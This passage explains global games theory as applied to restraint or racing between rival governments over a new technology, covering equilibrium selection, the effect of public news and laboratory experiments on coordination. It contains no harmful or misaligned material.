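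The theorem also covers only a single decision. In his lecture slides, Yildiz describes later models with repeated decisions, and their results differ. In one, θ drifts at random over time, and many players are matched in pairs and can change their choices often but not at will. The risk-dominant action is still selected. In another, speculators can attack a regime repeatedly, and for some starting beliefs several equilibria return once the regime has survived the first attack. Everyone then knows that the regime is not at its weakest, which can remove the starting point of the chain. Years of visible mutual restraint might have the same effect for two governments, at least until the technology changed.

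### States with different stakes

Two rivals rarely have the same payoffs. Daisuke Oyama (2024) sets out the proof for unequal payoffs in his lecture slides *Global Games*. Each state needs a minimum level of confidence that its rival will hold back before it will do the same. In the running example, that minimum is 1 − θ for both states. As the noise vanishes, both states hold back if the two minimums add up to less than 100%, and both race if they add up to more.

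Suppose a country with a comfortable lead will hold back if it is at least 30% sure that its rival will too, while the country behind needs to be 60% sure. The two requirements add up to 90%, which is below 100%, so both choose restraint. If the country behind became more nervous and needed to be 80% sure, the total would be 110% and both would race, even though the leader's requirement had not changed.

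The proof again looks at states whose readings are exactly at their cutoffs. Each state assigns a probability to its rival having read above the rival's own cutoff, and these two probabilities always add up to 100%. When the cutoffs differ, the state with the higher cutoff assigns the higher probability. A nervous state needs this extra confidence, so its cutoff is slightly higher than its rival's. As the errors shrink, so does the gap between the cutoffs, until both states switch at practically the same θ.

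Lowering either state's requirement by ten points therefore has the same effect on the total, so reassuring the calmer of two rivals can help as much as reassuring the more nervous one.

### From currency attacks to larger games

The method became widely used after Morris and Shin's *Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks* (1998) applied it to a problem that central banks cared about. A government promises to hold its currency at a fixed rate, and many speculators each decide whether to pay a fee to bet against it. If enough do, defending the rate becomes too expensive, the government gives up, and the attackers profit. If too few do, they lose the fee. When everyone knows the state of the economy, there is a range of conditions in which an attack succeeds if speculators expect it to, and nobody attacks if they don't. A government can't use such a model to predict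 whether a higher fee would prevent an attack.

Slightly noisy private readings of the economy remove the ambiguity. A speculator whose reading is exactly at the cutoff considers every share of attackers, from none to all, equally likely. Suppose he gains 0.5, before paying the fee, if the currency falls, and it takes 40% of speculators to bring it down. He sees a 60% chance of success, worth 0.3, so he attacks if the fee is below 0.3. If the government could withstand 70% of speculators, he would attack only if the fee were below 0.15. The model therefore gives definite predictions about the effects of fees, defences and the amount of speculative money.

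Central banks still use this approach. In *Multiple equilibria?*, a 2026 discussion paper from Germany's Bundesbank, Anand and König recommend global games for judging when emergency lending, disclosure rules or extra capital requirements can make a financial system more stable.

A technology race can also involve more than two states, and each can choose among several speeds. *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities* (Frankel, Morris and Pauzner, 2001) covers games with any number of players and actions. It proves that a single outcome still survives as the noise vanishes, but which outcome survives may depend on the exact form of the noise, such as whose readings are more accurate.

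In one of Morris and Shin's examples, which has three identical players, the form of the noise doesn't affect the outcome. In a race, suppose a state that holds back loses 1 if both rivals race and a smaller amount z if only one does. States hold back when θ is above (1 + z)/3. This cutoff is 0.6 if a single racing rival does most of the harm (z = 0.8) and 0.4 if it does little (z = 0.2). The cutoffs stay the same even if two of the states have far better intelligence than the third.

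That holds for identical states with two choices each. According to a table Oyama reproduces from other researchers, it also holds for any two states with two choices each, however unequal they are, but it can fail for three unequal states with two choices each, or two unequal states with three. So in a race between three unequal powers, or between two unequal powers that can choose slow, medium or fast, someone might know all the payoffs and still be unable to say which outcome small private errors would select.

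### Can the right doubts select anything?

*A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements* (Weinstein and Yildiz, 2007) raises a deeper objection, which applies even to two states with two choices. An action is rationalizable if it is the best reply to some belief about what the rival will do, where the belief allows only rival actions that are themselves rationalizable. When θ is common knowledge and lies between 0 and 1, racing and restraint are both rationalizable. The small doubts in a global game eliminate one of them. Weinstein and Yildiz proved that different but equally small doubts can eliminate the other one instead, if each action is dominant in some possible circumstances.

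They illustrate this with the economist Ariel Rubinstein's e-mail game. Suppose θ is either −0.4 or 0.4, with equal probability, and only country A finds out which. If θ is 0.4, A's computer automatically sends B a message. B's computer confirms receipt, A's confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 50% chance of getting lost, which ends the exchange.

If A learns that θ is −0.4, it races. If B has received no message, it thinks there is a two-thirds chance that θ is −0.4 and that A is racing, so B races too. If A knows that θ is 0.4 but has had no confirmation, it thinks there is a two-thirds chance that its message never arrived and that B is racing. At θ = 0.4, A holds back only if it is at least 60% sure that B will too, so A races. The same reasoning applies after any number of messages. Even after twenty, when both countries know that θ is 0.4 and know a great deal about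 each other's knowledge, both race.

Weinstein and Yildiz then replace −0.4 with 1.2, a value at which restraint is dominant. If A learns that this is the value, it chooses restraint. If B has heard nothing, it thinks A is probably holding back and does the same. This confidence extends to every number of messages, as fear did before, so both countries choose restraint at θ = 0.4, the opposite of what van Damme and Carlsson's theorem selects.

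An analyst who could ask each government what it believes, what it believes the other believes, and so on for nineteen rounds would get the same answers in both stories. The stories differ only in beliefs beyond those rounds, which nobody can observe. The ordinary global game can also produce either outcome if the players' starting beliefs vary as the noise shrinks, which can happen when the two sides share some news. The cutoff of 0.5 therefore depends on what kind of doubt the players have, as well as on the doubt being small.

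This objection has limits. In the second story, both countries initially gave a 50% chance to a world in which restraint was dominant. Weinstein and Yildiz acknowledge that the trick fails if the countries must also start out nearly certain that θ is 0.4. Under that requirement, small doubts can still lead everyone to race, but they cannot lead everyone to choose restraint. Weinstein and Yildiz consider the requirement appropriate when there was an earlier stage where everyone knew the odds. Many situations have no such stage, and rivalry over a new technology seems to be one of them, since no government has seen θ drawn from a known set of possibilities.

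Penta (2013), in *On the structure of rationalizability for arbitrary spaces of uncertainty*, objects that the test is often too demanding because it drops essentially all common knowledge about the payoffs. For example, if both governments were certain that restraint could never be dominant, the second story could not begin.

*Common belief foundations of global games* (Morris, Shin and Yildiz, 2016) gives the most direct reply. It attributes the result to rank beliefs. A player's rank belief is the probability it gives to having a higher payoff parameter than its opponent, which in the running example means having read a higher θ than its rival. If there is near common certainty about the players' rank beliefs, each player has only one rationalizable action. In the standard global game, each state thinks it equally likely that it has read higher or lower than its rival, which puts the cutoff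 at 0.5.

The reply makes the argument easier to apply to real governments, though it does not refute Weinstein and Yildiz, whose result holds whether or not anyone finds the required beliefs plausible. In *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games*, slides for an earlier version of the project, Morris and Shin (2007) raised the problem that nobody knows what the "noisy signals" are in real life. But historians and interviewers can at least try to find out whether officials think their rival is more alarmed than they are themselves.

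The cutoff depends on how likely each government thinks it is that its rival has read a lower θ. Suppose each puts that chance at 70%, and each knows the other does too. A government whose reading is exactly at the cutoff then expects its rival to race with probability 0.7, so the cutoff is 0.7. Governments that see themselves as unusually calm and their rivals as unusually jumpy would therefore race in cases where two governments that thought themselves typical would not. If each thought the other was probably the calmer one, the cutoff would be below 0.5.

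In the standard model, a state can only use its own reading to guess its rival's, but intelligence services also try to find out what the other side has been told. In *Observing Each Other's Observations in the Electronic Mail Game*, Grafenhofer and Kuhle (2018) gave each player a second private signal, about how many messages the other had received. When that signal is accurate enough, the game again has several equilibria. In some of them, one player acts mainly on its own information and the other acts mainly on what it has learned about the first player's information, which lets them predict each other well enough to coordinate on the riskier and better outcome. Playing safe whatever the signals show also remains an equilibrium. If two states spy on each other successfully, both outcomes may therefore be possible again.

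### How many steps do governments take?

The proof requires each government to reason repeatedly about the other's reasoning. With σ at 0.1, it takes six steps to show that a state with a reading of 0.4 must race, and 13 steps for a reading of 0.49. More accurate readings require more steps, because each step covers a range of readings comparable in size to the noise. With σ at 0.01, the same two conclusions take about 42 and 108 steps.

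A cabinet is unlikely to carry this reasoning through every step. If both governments stop after three steps and have the noisier readings, they will race when their reading is below 0.31 and choose restraint when it is above 0.69, but the theory doesn't determine what they do in between. With the more accurate readings, three steps determine their choices only below 0.07 and above 0.93. Better intelligence therefore makes the theorem's prediction sharper for perfect reasoners, but it leaves a wider range of readings without a prediction when governments stop early.

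In some games, long chains of beliefs about beliefs don't matter much. *Impact of Higher-Order Uncertainty*, by Weinstein and Yildiz, gives a stability condition under which the effect of these beliefs shrinks exponentially at higher levels, so the first few levels are enough for a good approximation. The approximation can fail badly when two players face an all-or-nothing choice. In the e-mail game, the players are as unable to coordinate after the twentieth message as after the first.

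Morris and Shin argue instead that players can reach the right answer without the chain of reasoning. A government only has to estimate θ and choose the risk-dominant action, which is the one that would be best if its rival were equally likely to race or hold back. This leads to the same choices as the equilibrium. The assumption about the rival is accurate only for a government at the cutoff. One that reads 0.8 with little noise should be nearly certain that its rival will hold back, but it chooses restraint under either belief.

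This makes the prediction more believable for governments that know little about each other than for two with a history. After decades of mutual restraint, a government that reads 0.45 would have good reason to put the chance that the other will keep holding back well above one half, and if it puts the chance above 55%, restraint is the better choice. The theorem implies that such confidence should unravel, because each side can reason step by step down to readings at which the other would certainly race. If neither side reasons that far, the confidence may last. Laboratory experiments can test how many steps people actually take, though only with stakes much smaller than a government's.

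## How public news moves the tipping point

Two governments that rely only on their own analysts switch from racing to restraint when their reading of θ, the value of restraint relative to racing, reaches 0.5, whatever the size of the analysts' errors. News that both governments read can move this switching point, because each government learns from it both something about θ and what its rival has just read.

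### A report that both sides see

Morris and Shin add a public report to the running example. The report gives an estimate y of θ with precision α. Each state has a private reading x with precision β, and all errors follow bell curves. A state's best estimate of θ is then the weighted average (αy + βx)/(α + β). The cutoff belief t is the estimate at which a state switches from racing to restraint.

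To find t, consider a state whose estimate is exactly t. It is indifferent between restraint and racing only if t equals the probability that its rival races. Calculating that probability takes three steps.

1. The rival uses the same cutoff and has seen the same report, so it races if its private reading is below t + (α/β)(t − y).
2. The state's best guess of the rival's reading is t. The variance of that guess is 1/(α + β) + 1/β, where the first part is the state's own doubt about θ and the second is the rival's error.
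3. Dividing the distance (α/β)(t − y) by the standard deviation of the guess gives √γ (t − y), where γ = α²(α + β) / (β(α + 2β)).

Write Φ(z) for the chance that a bell-curve variable comes out below a point z standard deviations above its average, so that Φ(0) is one half. The cutoff belief then solves

t = Φ(√γ (t − y)).

If y is 0.5, the solution is t = 0.5, as before. If y is lower, the cutoff rises, because a state at the cutoff then has a better estimate than the report alone would give, so its private reading must have been unusually good. It expects that its rival saw the same bad report without such good private news, and so is more likely to race. After a good report, the reverse happens and the cutoff falls.

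### How far a small piece of bad news goes

Let α = 2 and β = 1, so γ = 3, and suppose the report falls from 0.50 to 0.49. A state at the old cutoff now thinks its rival is 0.69 percentage points more likely to race, so the cutoff rises by 0.0069. The higher cutoff then raises the rival's probability of racing by 69% of the cutoff's increase, which pushes the cutoff up further. The rises of 0.0069, 0.0048, 0.0033 and so on add up to about 0.022.

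In this case, a state holds back only if its private reading is at least 3t − 2y, and the news raises that threshold by about 0.087. If the cutoff belief t had stayed at 0.5, the threshold would have risen by 0.02, just enough to offset the report's weight in the state's estimate. Morris and Shin call the ratio of the actual rise to this smaller one, about 4.4 here, the publicity multiplier. For given precisions, the multiplier is largest when y and t are both 0.5, where public and private information agree.

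Suppose news breaks that one country is further ahead than people thought, and both governments take this to mean that a lead would be more decisive. Each government lowers its estimate of θ a little. Each also expects the other to be more likely to escalate, and knows that the other expects the same of it. This second effect accounts for about three quarters of the total effect in this example, and a secret briefing with the same content would not produce it. The model gives both states the same θ, but such a report might frighten only the country that is behind. Both could still escalate in that case, since fear on one side can tip both, at least when private errors are very small.

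The errors in this example are very large, with standard deviations of 0.7 and 1, while the contested range runs from 0 to 1. The next table uses standard deviations of 0.2 for the public report and 0.1 for the private readings, so γ is about 3.5.

| Public report (y) | Cutoff belief (t) | Private reading needed for restraint | Private reading needed if t stayed at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.55 |
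| 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.53 |
| 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.48 |

These are the precisions from the earlier example, in which a state combined a public figure of 0.4 with its analysts' figure of 0.65 to get an estimate of 0.6. With a cutoff of 0.5, the state would choose restraint. But a public report of 0.4 raises the cutoff to 0.73, so it races. It needs to be only 40% confident that its rival will hold back, but it is about 5% confident. If the public figure had been 0.6 and the state's estimate the same, it would have held back.

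The report may also be wrong. Suppose θ is really 0.6. If the report is 0.5, both states hold back 71% of the time, but if it is 0.4, an error of one standard deviation, both race 97% of the time.

A report can have this effect even when it barely changes anyone's estimate of θ. Suppose the public report has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the private readings have one of 0.028. The report then gets only 7% of the weight in each state's estimate, yet a report of 0.4 still raises the cutoff to 0.78. With signals this precise, though, the report is seldom far from the truth, so few states will have an estimate of 0.6 when the public figure is 0.4. If the private readings keep improving while the public report does not, the cutoff returns to 0.5 and the report no longer affects it.

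Some evidence suggests that people treat public news this way. Morris and Shin note that financial markets seem to overreact when central bankers state the obvious. They also cite a 1998 study by Chwe of advertising during the Super Bowl, the most-watched American football game, where advertisers pay more per viewer than they would for a smaller audience. Chwe found that the companies paying this premium tend to sell things people want partly because others have them, such as Apple computers or beer, rather than things like batteries. Morris and Shin call this an indirect test. It is evidence of how much advertisers think common knowledge is worth, which is quite different from how a cabinet reacts to a front-page intelligence story.

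### When two equilibria come back

A small increase in the cutoff raises the payoff from restraint at the cutoff by the same amount, but it also makes the rival more likely to race. Near t = y, the second effect is √(γ/2π) times as large as the first. If γ is below 2π (about 6.28), this factor is less than 1 and there is a single cutoff. If γ is above 2π, the equation has three solutions for some values of y: a low cutoff, at which both states hold back under most conditions; a high cutoff, at which both race under most conditions; and an unstable cutoff between them.

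With the standard deviation of the private readings fixed at 0.1, a change in the public report moves the cutoff more when the report is more accurate. When the report's standard deviation is 0.2, a fall in y from 0.50 to 0.49 raises the cutoff to 0.53. At 0.18, the same fall raises it to 0.61. Below about 0.174, γ exceeds 2π and two stable equilibria return. If the public report is as accurate as the private readings, both equilibria exist for any report between 0.25 and 0.75. After a report of 0.4, for example, the two states could hold back at almost any estimate above 0, or race at almost any estimate below 1.

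Public news can therefore tip a rivalry in two ways. With a single equilibrium, the response to news may be very steep, but it is continuous and reverses if the news does. An analyst who knew the precisions could calculate the response. With two equilibria, the states can switch from restraint to racing even if y does not change, because each has come to expect the other to race. As Schelling argued, anything that draws their attention could trigger this switch.

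News can also remove one of the two equilibria. In the last example, if y falls just below 0.25, the restrained equilibrium disappears. The only remaining cutoff is close to 1, although a cutoff of 0.06 was possible just before the drop. When y recovers to 0.3, restraint becomes possible again, but nothing in the model brings the states back to it.

Morris and Shin also give a condition that guarantees a single equilibrium for more general payoffs. The condition is stricter when a rival's choice matters more relative to θ. If the rival's choice matters twice as much, the public report can be only half as precise before the condition fails. A race in which falling behind is especially harmful is therefore easier to push into the range with two equilibria.

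All this assumes that the two sides held the same beliefs before the report. *A Global Game with Heterogenous Priors* (2013) drops that assumption and finds that if the players' initial beliefs differ enough, the game has a single equilibrium whatever the public signal. In one version, a sufficiently precise public signal helps to produce a single equilibrium, the opposite of Morris and Shin's result. Rival governments often disagree about what a technology can do, so a shared report may coordinate them less well than the basic model implies.

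### News that the players make themselves

In Morris and Shin's model, the accuracy of the public report does not depend on how much the players know privately. But some of the news that governments follow comes from other players' actions, such as trading in suppliers' shares or a rival's large purchases of equipment. Angeletos and Werning (2006), in *Crises and Prices*, showed that such news can overturn the result that small private errors leave a single equilibrium.

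In one model, players trade a financial asset and then decide whether to attack a regime, such as a currency peg. Each player trades on a private estimate of the regime's strength, so the price reflects their combined information, with some noise from random changes in the asset's supply. Everyone sees the price, so it serves as a public signal.

When people have more accurate private signals, they trade on them more heavily, which makes the price, a public signal, more accurate too. At the edge of the range with a single equilibrium, if the error in the public signal halves, the private error must fall to a quarter to stay at that edge. But in this market, halving the private error cuts the error in the price to a quarter, so the price improves too fast for the equilibrium to stay unique. If private information keeps improving, two equilibria return.

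The result also holds without a market. In another version of the model, everyone sees a noisy measure of how many others are attacking, and several outcomes again become possible when the noise is small. In the simplest version, a few randomly chosen people announce their private readings on a talk show. In the running example, if just one scientist as well informed as each government's analysts announced her reading, both equilibria could exist whenever the standard deviation of such readings was below about 0.33.

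Even when there is only one equilibrium, better private information can make the outcome more sensitive to random errors in the price. If two governments improved their intelligence services, random errors in the public news might therefore matter more than before.

The effect of public news depends on how closely players' visible actions reflect what they know. Angeletos and Werning show that, for multiple equilibria to survive as private information improves, the public signal's precision has to grow faster than the square root of the private precision. When the signal is an asset's price and the asset's payout carries an extra risk unrelated to the regime, people trade more cautiously and the price can't become accurate enough, so very good private information leaves a single equilibrium. This result does not hold if the payout depends on the attack itself. A government that hides its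 purchases, or makes them for many unrelated reasons, would similarly make the public signal less accurate.

Tsyvinski, Mukherji and Hellwig (2006) go further in *Self-Fulfilling Currency Crises*, concluding that the uniqueness results from global games do not apply to currency crises in which markets set the interest rate. In their model, the interest rate affects both who holds which assets and whether the government devalues, which produces several equilibria. Adding noisy private signals changes this only in special cases. A race between two governments has no such market price, so their result is more a warning about the method than a finding about arms races.

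Private information about behaviour can also allow several equilibria. In *Observing Actions in Global Games* (2021), each player privately observes the size of an attack relative to the regime's strength. Several equilibria exist if the observation has a standard deviation below about 0.4. A larger attack is visible to more people, who then join it. Grafenhofer and Kuhle found a similar result for players who spy on each other's information.

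A single visible first move can be less disruptive. In *The Signaling Role of Leaders in Global Games* (2022), a leader who is unsure of the true conditions acts first, and the followers treat that action as a signal. After the leader moves, the followers' game may have several equilibria, but the whole game has only one if the noise is large enough.

These results make the theory hard to apply to a particular rivalry. Whether there is one equilibrium or two depends on how precise public signals are relative to private ones. Morris and Shin's 2007 slides list this among the recent criticisms of global games. An outsider could perhaps estimate the accuracy of a public report by checking it against later events. It is much harder to measure the accuracy of two governments' secret assessments, or how well each government can infer the other's assessment from its behaviour.

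### News that keeps arriving

Restraint has to last through many rounds of news, and everyone can see that it has lasted so far. *Dynamic Global Games of Regime Change* (Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, 2007) develops the model of repeated attacks mentioned earlier, which Yildiz summarises in his slides. Players receive new private signals each period, and the regime falls if the share of players who attack exceeds its strength.

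The first period works like a one-shot game. If the regime survives it, there is an equilibrium in which nobody attacks again, and this is the only equilibrium if people initially thought the regime was weak. If they thought it was strong, there are also equilibria with later attacks, and if they thought it was very strong, there are infinitely many equilibria, with any number of attacks. A regime that initially looks weak faces a large first attack, so surviving is good evidence that it is strong. Survival is much weaker evidence for a regime that already looked strong, because the first attack on it is small.

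If the regime is an agreement on restraint among many parties, the model allows for long quiet periods between crises but doesn't determine when the crises come. It also implies that an agreement gains more from surviving a serious scare than a mild one.

The size of each piece of news matters in another model Yildiz describes, which he and Morris published in 2019. In this model, θ changes a little in most periods and a lot in a few, while very large private errors are rare. When θ is in a middle range, both choices remain possible after a small change, so players can keep doing what they did before. After a large change for the worse, racing is the only choice left if it is risk-dominant.

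The reason is what each state infers about its rival's reading. If large changes almost never happened, a state whose reading was far below last period's θ would expect its rival's reading to be higher than its own, because errors tend to cancel out. When large changes happen occasionally, it concludes that θ has probably fallen for both. It then believes its rival is about equally likely to have a higher or a lower reading, and that belief leads players to the risk-dominant action.

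In such a world, two restrained states could stay restrained through a series of mildly bad reports, provided θ stayed in the middle range, and then both start racing after one shock no larger than the earlier reports combined. Mildly good news afterwards might not make them stop. In the model with a single public report, by contrast, the response is steep and reversible. Which model applies depends on whether governments think the technology might suddenly change by a large amount.

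### Can accurate news do harm?

People rely on public news partly to predict each other, so they may rely on it too much, and a poor report can then lead them all to make the same mistake. Morris and Shin made this argument in *Social Value of Public Information* (2002), using a different game. Each player wants to choose a number close to θ and also close to what the others choose, with a weight r on matching the others. Players then give the public report a weight of α/(α + β(1 − r)) in their choices, which is more than the α/(α + β) that its accuracy justifies. In this model the gains from matching others cancel out across the population, so social welfare depends only on how close the choices are to θ.

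The economist Lars Svensson replied in 2006 that the model was an argument for transparency. He accepted the mathematics but pointed out that a small improvement in the public report makes people worse off only if r is above one half and α is below (2r − 1)(1 − r)β. That limit is never higher than β/8, so the public report must be less than one-eighth as precise as a private reading. Svensson thought this unlikely for central banks, which put considerable effort into their forecasts.

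At r = 0.75, the value most favourable to Morris and Shin, a public report with an eighth of the private precision raises the average squared error in people's choices by a third compared with having no report. A report with half the private precision leaves the error unchanged, and one with equal precision lowers it by about a third. A very poor report can therefore be worse than none, but one as precise as people's private information is always better than none.

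In the race, the gains from matching do not cancel out. Whenever θ is above 0, two states that both hold back are better off than two that both race, so the direction of an error in the news matters as well as its size. With the precisions in the table, if θ is 0.4 and the report is correct, both states almost certainly race and get nothing. If the report is mistakenly 0.6, both hold back 97% of the time and get 0.4 each. With the opposite mistake, a report of 0.4 when θ is 0.6, both lose the benefits of restraint.

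A government or institute could not exploit this for long by publishing optimistic figures. The calculation assumes both states know the report is right on average, and they would discount figures from a source they knew was biased towards calm.

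## What laboratory experiments show

Economists have tested these predictions on students playing for small sums of money. In a typical experiment, each player chooses between a safe option, which pays a fixed amount, and a risky one, which pays more but only if enough other players choose it too. The risky option corresponds to restraint and the safe one to racing, which has a payoff of 0 in the basic game whatever the rival does. In experiments that imitate a currency crisis, attacking the currency corresponds to restraint, because a speculator who attacks alone loses his fee.

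None of these games lets one player strike another first. They test the fear of being the only player to choose the risky option, and offer little evidence about Schelling's fear of surprise attack.

### Fifteen speculators

Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2001), in *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture*, tested Morris and Shin's currency model on 345 students in Frankfurt and Barcelona, who chose between two options in groups of 15. Option A paid a fixed 20 points in one half of the session and 50 in the other. Option B paid Y points if enough of the group chose it, and nothing otherwise. The computer picked Y at random between 10 and 90. B needed fewer people when Y was higher; in most sessions, it needed ten when Y was 40 and five when Y was 60.

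In 13 sessions, all players saw Y exactly. In the other 12, each player saw only a private reading of Y, which could be wrong by up to 10 in either direction. Every player made 160 decisions, and after each round of ten decisions they learned the true values of Y and how many people had chosen B.

About 92% of the time, a player's ten choices in a round fitted a cutoff, with A chosen below some value and B above it. The values appeared in random order, so nothing on the screen prompted this pattern. The table gives the average cutoffs under the most common settings. A lower cutoff means people chose the risky option, B, more often, which corresponds to more restraint.

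| | A pays 20 | A pays 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Best cutoff for the group | 20 | 50 |
| Predicted cutoff with private readings | 41.8 | 66.0 |
| Observed cutoff with private readings | 42.0 | 57.0 |
| Observed cutoff with public information | 37.8 | 52.6 |

The prediction for private readings was almost exact when A paid 20, but players were clearly more willing to take the risk than predicted when A paid 50. The cutoffs still moved as predicted, rising when the safe option paid more and falling when B needed fewer people.

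Cutoffs varied about as much from group to group when everyone saw Y as when players had private readings. One might expect more variation with public information, because the theory then allows any cutoff between the value of A and 76 in these sessions. Within a group, the range of Y in which B sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed was 2.6 points wide on average with public information and 3.7 with private readings, a difference on the edge of significance at the 10% level. Heinemann and colleagues conclude that public information does not make behaviour less predictable. In the published version, *The Theory of Global Games on Test* (2004), they again report only small differences between the two conditions, with public information moving players towards the outcome best for the group.

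This is encouraging for anyone who wants rivals to share facts, but the public information in this experiment was exactly true. In Morris and Shin's model, tipping comes from a noisy public report that players see alongside private readings. Cornand (2006) came closer to that situation by adding a public signal to the private one in the same kind of game. *Equilibrium selection through incomplete information in coordination games* (Cabrales, Nagel and Armenter, 2007) reports that players relied more on the public signal than on the private one. Morris and Shin predict an effect in that direction, but it counts as overreaction only if the public signal was no more accurate than the private one.

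The order of play also mattered. When A was 20, groups that had already played with A at 50 had a cutoff about 5 points lower than groups that started at 20. At 50, the risky option was worth choosing only at values of Y where it needed fewer people, so groups got close to the best outcome. One explanation Heinemann and colleagues offer is that this made players trust each other more, and that the trust lasted when the game became harder. If so, two rivals might benefit from starting with an easy agreement.

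### Pairs who learn from disappointment

Cabrales and colleagues studied pairs of players, which are closer to a race between two states. Their 176 students in Barcelona played 50 rounds, usually with a new partner each time. If both players took the risky option, each got 80, but a player who took it alone got 0. The safe option paid X, which was 50, 60, 70, 80 or 90. In the basic game's terms, θ is 1 − X/80, so θ was never above 0.375 and the safe option was risk-dominant at every value of X.

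With private signals about X, the reasoning takes only four steps and ends with everyone playing safe at every signal. When both players know X, mutual risk-taking is also an equilibrium whenever X is below 80.

When X was 50 and both players knew it, they took the risk 62% of the time. When players had private signals instead, those who received the most favourable one took the risk 33% of the time overall, and only about 12% of the time by the final rounds. Part of this gap may exist because that signal meant X could be either 50 or 60. But the two conditions did not differ significantly in the first five rounds, so most of the gap seems to have developed through play. Private doubt did drive out cooperation, as van Damme and Carlsson's theorem implies, but it took about 30 rounds.

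The players don't seem to have reached that outcome by reasoning, since nothing in their written comments suggested that they had worked through the four steps. They took a risk, got nothing, and became less willing to try again. Van Damme and Carlsson had suspected that learning might justify their result better than pure logic. That makes the result harder to apply to governments, which won't get 30 attempts at the same decision.

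Groups learned the predicted play less reliably in a second version of the game. Cabrales and colleagues changed the payoffs so that the five values of θ stayed the same, but a player lost only 40% as much by choosing wrongly. When X is 50, for example, a player in the first version gains 30 by matching a partner who takes the risk and loses 50 by taking it alone. In the second version, those amounts are 12 and 20. The ratio is the same, so the theoretical prediction is too. Yet only four of the eight groups with private signals ended up playing safe at the most favourable signal. Two groups settled on taking the risk, and the other two took it 60% and 66% of the time.

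θ is enough to find the equilibrium, but not to determine how strong people's incentives are to play it. When a mistake reduces a player's payoff only slightly, a group can stay for a long time in an outcome that the theorem rules out.

### When better information helps

According to the theorem, players with very accurate private readings should switch at the point where risk dominance changes. Szkup and Trevino, in *Sentiments, strategic uncertainty, and information structures in coordination games*, tested this with 202 students at New York University. Each student had the same partner for 50 rounds and chose in each round whether to pay 18 tokens to invest in a project worth v. The investment succeeded if both players invested, or if only one did and v was at least 100. Two players who trusted each other completely would invest whenever v was above 18, whereas the risk-dominant cutoff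 is 36.

The value v had an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 50. Some players received more accurate signals than others. The table covers the 144 students whom Szkup and Trevino did not ask about their beliefs.

| Standard deviation of the signal's error | Predicted cutoff | Observed cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18.7 | 35.8 |
| 10 | 28.3 | 40.2 |
| 1 | 35.3 | 27.6 |
| 0 | anything from 18 to 100 | 22.1 |

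The predicted cutoff rises with accuracy because both players know that v averages 50. This shared knowledge works like a favourable public report, and it matters less as private signals improve.

The students did the opposite of what the theory predicted. Those with the most accurate noisy signals invested far more readily than predicted, while those with the least accurate signals invested far less readily. With exact information, more than three quarters used the best possible cutoff of 18. Accurate signals therefore helped players more than the theory predicted. With an error of 1, players averaged 34.5 tokens a round, when following the theory would have earned them an expected 23.6. With an error of 20, they averaged 29.7 instead of the expected 31.4.

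Szkup and Trevino found similar cutoffs when they gave players with accurate signals a new partner every round, which suggests that trust built up over 50 rounds with the same partner does not explain their result. The result is still hard to reconcile with the one from Barcelona, where private signals gradually led pairs to the risk-dominant choice. One possible reason for the difference is that the New York players had many rounds in which cooperation was both attractive and risk-dominant, since v was above 36 about 61% of the time, while the Barcelona players had none.

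A cutoff of 27.6 is equivalent to a θ of about 0.35 in the basic game, well below the theoretical 0.5. If governments behave like the New York students, better intelligence about a technology could make restraint easier at values of θ where the theorem predicts a race.

### Too few steps or too much optimism?

One explanation for these departures is that people stop reasoning early. Heinemann and colleagues cite several experiments in which participants failed to go beyond about three levels of beliefs about beliefs. People who stop there don't reach common knowledge even when they all see the same number, so small private errors can't remove it. That would explain why behaviour differed so little between public information and private readings.

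Players who don't calculate an equilibrium still have to guess what others will do. In the speculation experiment, the cutoffs under public information are consistent with players guessing that each other player has a two-thirds chance of choosing the risky option. Heinemann and colleagues warn that this was not a fair test, since they chose the number after looking at the data. But the cutoff for Szkup and Trevino's players with accurate signals implies almost the same probability. At that cutoff, 27.6, investing is profitable on average only if the partner is at least 65% likely to invest. In theory, that likelihood is about one half.

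Szkup and Trevino think that players' optimism about each other depends on how well they understand the situation. They asked another 58 students to estimate v and the chance that their partner had invested, and paid them for accuracy. The estimates of v were right on average, especially with the better signals. But players overestimated their partner's willingness to invest when signals were accurate and underestimated it when signals were noisy. Uncertainty about the project seems to have made players doubt that their partner would invest. Szkup and Trevino also consider limited reasoning and several other theories, and argue that none explains the whole pattern.

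The players stated their beliefs about their partner after making their own choice, so some may have been justifying that choice. Even so, the explanation suggests a danger that the standard model misses: uncertainty about how close a technology is to working may by itself make a government more suspicious of its rival.

### Putting a price on distrust

Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004), in *Measuring Strategic Uncertainty in Coordination Games*, measured how risky people find it to depend on others. They offered 174 students in Frankfurt and Barcelona a choice between a sure sum, from €1.50 to €15, and a chance of winning €15. In some choices, the chance was a lottery that paid out two times in three. In others, it paid out if enough members of a group of four, seven or ten also chose it. Players did not learn the results until the end, so their choices reflect what they expected before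 any experience. The data also include 86 people from a meeting in Cologne, mostly members of the high-IQ society Mensa, who played for smaller sums.

People who avoided the lottery also tended to avoid depending on others. In Frankfurt, 55% valued the game above the lottery when success required only a third of the other players, but 76% valued it below the lottery when success required all of them.

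The Frankfurt players were right to worry about games in which everyone had to cooperate, but most did not worry enough. Judging by their choices when the sure sum was only €1.50, a tenth of the prize, four random players who all had to cooperate would succeed 37% of the time, and ten would succeed 2% of the time. In games that needed everyone, 70% of players overestimated the chance of success. When a third of the others was enough, more players underestimated the chance of success than overestimated it. An agreement that fails if a single party defects may therefore look safer than it is.

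Pairs can coordinate much better than large groups. In earlier experiments by Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, which Heinemann and colleagues discuss, pairs reached the best outcome even in unfavourable conditions, while groups of 14 to 16 whose success depended on every member never did better than the safe outcome. A race between two powers could therefore be much easier to stop than one among many.

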